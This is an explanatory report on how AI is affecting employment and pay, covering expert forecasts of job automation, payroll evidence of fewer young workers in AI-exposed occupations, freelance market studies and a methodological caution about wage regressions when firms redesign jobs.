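The panel answered in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a 50% chance by 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

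Even this milestone falls well short of full automation. If half of all work is physical, 90% of the rest is only 45% of all tasks. With σ at one half and free AI labour, output would then be 1.8 to 3.3 times as high, depending on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. But a system could meet the definition while costing five times as much as a person, and few firms would then have a reason to use it.

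The dates may also be too late. The same panel forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. Experts who underestimate progress on software tasks might still be right about whole occupations, which also involve the open-ended work that Kapoor and colleagues find AI does badly.

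## What do data from firms and workers show?

The theories predict three patterns that we might see in firms:

| Pattern | Theory behind it | Number of people in the job | Content of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks shrink inside stable jobs | Standard task model | Rises or falls, depending on demand | Familiar tasks, with less time on the automated ones |
| Firms redraw jobs | Models of bundles and chains | Some roles disappear while others widen | New combinations of tasks |
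| Firms stop filling a role | Agents that do whole jobs | Falls, probably through less hiring at first | No tasks left for a person |

Employment figures alone can't distinguish AI performing entire jobs from AI making workers more productive. Suppose AI makes a team of 20 people 25% more productive, and demand for the team's work stays the same. The firm then needs only 16 people. If four people leave in a normal year, the firm can get there by not replacing them, without layoffs and without AI taking over anyone's entire job.

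### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and co-authors.

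From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The study's headline number has changed with each version. It was 13% in August 2025 and 16% that November, both from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% comes from the simpler comparison above, which gave 15% for July 2025, so by that measure the gap has widened by about four percentage points in a year. The 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different methods.

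This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers left or lost those jobs less often than before. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, although the data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. In occupations where delegation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than one point lower for workers over 40. Collaborative use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

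This fits Gans's example of a senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI and no longer needs a junior colleague, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can do the junior colleague's whole job. The gap had reached 15% by July 2025, and three months later the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI caused the early part of the gap, it was probably because AI helped other staff do more or because employers expected AI to improve.

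### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Some economists blame higher interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Others point to remote work, which may make it harder to train new staff, or to the pandemic's effects on education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

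| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, as the same economists argued in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). But their measure of interest-rate sensitivity mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work.

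Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it removes about half of the gap among firms followed since 2018 and more than two-thirds among those followed since 2021. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks. The data can't show whether education or AI explains this part of the gap, because graduates are rare in the least exposed jobs.

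Employment of young people in exposed jobs rose during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 or so reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022. A return to normal can't explain the other 17, which came later.

The largest doubt is whether the finding applies to the whole country. The decline is well documented among the ADP clients in the study, but its national size is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1, which excludes the ADP figure. The ADP clients are larger than typical American firms and have more workers in exposed occupations.

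### Studies that find little effect on jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. They cite several other studies that find no general decline in exposed jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which classifies 921 occupations, also reports no simple pattern of displacement.

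*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, finds an effect on pay instead. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude conversations to measure their exposure to AI. After 2023, the highly exposed occupations had no detectable change in employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and insignificant for top earners.

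These results conflict less than they appear to. Edlich and Slok compare whole occupations, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large fall in their employment could easily be hidden in an occupation's average. The ADP data also show slightly slower growth in base pay among people who stayed at the same firm in exposed jobs. This slowdown affected older workers too, and it was small compared with the gap in employment.

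Averages may also combine jobs in which AI has opposite effects. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. The study distinguished automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it, and only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses. The wage result supports Autor and Thompson's theory, but the job losses do not, since in their model employment rises when a job becomes easier to enter. That prediction depends on customers buying much more when the price falls, and they may not have done so.

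### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. The report attributes the gap to people firms never hired, not to layoffs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The report names AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

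The estimate of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs depends on a projection. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have produced about 33.4 million. About 700,000 of the missing jobs were lost since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued. If the trend had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, there would be no gap.

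The report's figures on job postings are more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. This is consistent with the payroll data, but industries that adopted AI early may also have hired most heavily during the pandemic.

RAISE US aims to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). The group therefore has a stake in the subject, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong.

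### Freelance markets

Freelance markets should show the effects of AI on whole pieces of work sooner than ordinary employment will. As Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out, a company can let a freelancer's contract expire with no severance pay and little other cost. Most freelance work also comes as a defined task that requires little knowledge of the company.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared how demand for freelancers changed after ChatGPT appeared in types of work more and less exposed to AI. In translation, the most exposed type, contracts fell by about 7% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the study, the fall was 9.6%.

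The loss of contracts is far smaller than translation's exposure score of 80%, which is the share of tasks that AI could speed up. But the study probably understates the loss, because it includes only freelancers whose profiles were still visible in March 2026 and misses anyone who had closed their account. It also counts contracts without measuring their value.

#### Do clients still pay for skill?

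Siddiq and Zhang's main question is how clients choose between freelancers. They built a statistical model that predicts each person's contracts from four kinds of information:

- **Self-presentation**, such as the profile description and listed skills.
- **Credentials**, such as education and past employment.
- **Reputation**, such as ratings and comments from earlier clients.
- **Price**, which is the hourly rate the freelancer asks for.

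They then calculated how much each kind contributes to the prediction by fitting the model with all 16 possible combinations of the four and averaging the difference that adding each one made. After ChatGPT appeared, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work, while price's contribution rose by 1.1%.

The contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so some had to fall when demand did, which makes the rise in price's contribution more informative. Siddiq and Zhang also find that demand moved towards cheaper freelancers and that highly qualified ones lost part of their advantage. They conclude that AI is making freelancers more interchangeable to clients.

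Credentials and reputation lost about as much weight as self-presentation, even though AI can't easily produce a degree or years of good ratings. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that clients stopped trusting profiles because AI can write a good one for anybody. The evidence is limited because most of the profile information comes from a single snapshot in March 2026, not from what clients saw when they hired.

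#### New combinations of tasks

In the report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin and colleagues listed every pair of tasks in each job post and checked how often clients had requested the two together before generative AI. They call a pair uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 earlier posts. Uncommon pairs make up 8.4% of the pairs in posts that involve AI and 2.4% in other posts. One of the new projects combines AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics.

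Clients rarely asked for AI tasks before, but in 98.6% of the uncommon task pairs in AI-related posts, each task had appeared in at least 200 earlier posts. The combination is therefore usually newer than the tasks in it. More than half of the uncommon pairs join an AI task to a traditional one, and just over a quarter join two traditional tasks, so clients are mainly adding AI work to ordinary projects. There is weaker evidence that AI leads them to regroup ordinary tasks.

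AI-related projects also involve more work. On hourly contracts for these projects, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than on other contracts for the same type of work, but clients offered hourly rates that were only 1.5% higher. The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for extra time, which agrees with Siddiq and Zhang's finding that skill does not bring a growing premium.

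The types of work people often use ChatGPT for have tended to lose share on Upwork, but similar types of work can still move in opposite directions. Mobile and web development both consist largely of programming, yet from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, mobile development's share of all Upwork posts rose by 2.3 percentage points while web development's fell by 2.0.

These shares don't show whether clients are buying more or less work overall. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expects faster AI automation and partly because changes to Google search are bringing it fewer new clients. New kinds of projects are not growing fast enough to prevent the cut.

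### How a wage study can get the sign wrong

Like many economists, Edlich and Slok compare how pay changed in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and treat the difference as AI's effect. In the first version of *Endogenous Task Bundling*, Gans shows that this method can estimate a positive effect when the true one is negative, or the reverse, if firms are also changing which tasks belong to each job.

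The regression assumes that employers still pay workers for the same set of activities. Once AI takes over some of them, a firm can combine the remaining activities into one broad role or divide them among specialists. This choice changes which skills determine pay, so a skill that had no influence on the old wage may become the main influence on the new one.

Suppose that each 10 points of exposure would lower pay by 2% if jobs kept their boundaries. Firms also redesign jobs more often where exposure is higher, and the redesign has its own effect on pay. With invented numbers, the regression would find:

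| What firms do with exposed jobs | Effect with old boundaries | Effect of redesign | Result of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as they are | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Split them into specialist roles | −2% | +3% | +1% |
| Merge the remaining tasks into broader roles | −2% | −1% | −3% |

In the second row, specialists earn more because each does only the work they do best. An economist who saw only exposure and pay would conclude that AI raises wages, and might wrongly expect the same in an occupation that firms leave intact. The error can go in either direction, so no standard correction exists. The regression still describes how average pay changed in exposed jobs, but it is misleading when used to explain why pay changed or to forecast pay in jobs that firms redesign differently.

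The revised paper's abstract omits this result and focuses on where the boundaries of jobs fall. In the abstract, Gans also says that gradual technological change can noticeably alter what a job contains while the savings from moving its boundaries stay tiny. Evidence that firms are redrawing jobs therefore does not show large productivity gains.

### What data would avoid the error?

To separate the two effects, an economist needs to know which tasks each role contained before and after a firm adopted AI, who does those tasks now, and what each person earns. They could then compare exposed jobs that kept their boundaries with those that firms split or merged. They also need data that follow individual workers, because average pay in a job can rise when different people move into it, as in Freund and Mann's simulation.

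Existing sources each supply part of this:

- **Official task lists.** *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares versions of O*NET and labels a task as unbundled if it used to be part of a broader one, or consolidated if it combines several. O*NET lists only representative tasks, so a task that is missing from the old version may not be new.
- **Job advertisements.** *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) uses 750 million Chinese advertisements to find pairs of tasks that increasingly appear together. Some advertisements for assembly workers now mention record-keeping and coordination between departments. But the paper warns that employers may simply be copying standard phrases.
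- **AI conversations.** Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, report that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concern a task from someone else's occupation. The figure is 16.8% of all work messages. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI, so jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. The messages don't reveal whether an employer has changed anyone's duties or pay.

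Even complete records would not establish cause, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that reorganise first may be better managed or growing faster anyway. An experiment can avoid this problem if researchers decide which firms receive help. In a 2026 field experiment, Kim and co-authors studied startups that learned how to reorganise production around AI. This is closer to Bresnahan's idea of replacing a whole system than a trial of an AI assistant is. But startups have few old routines to dismantle, so what works for them may be slower and more expensive in an established company.

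Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that startups built around AI have fewer employees and a larger share of technical and senior staff. Their main sample covers only firms that existed throughout the period, few of which have fewer than ten employees. If new companies take business from old ones without ever creating junior roles, the absence of those roles will not show up in this sample.
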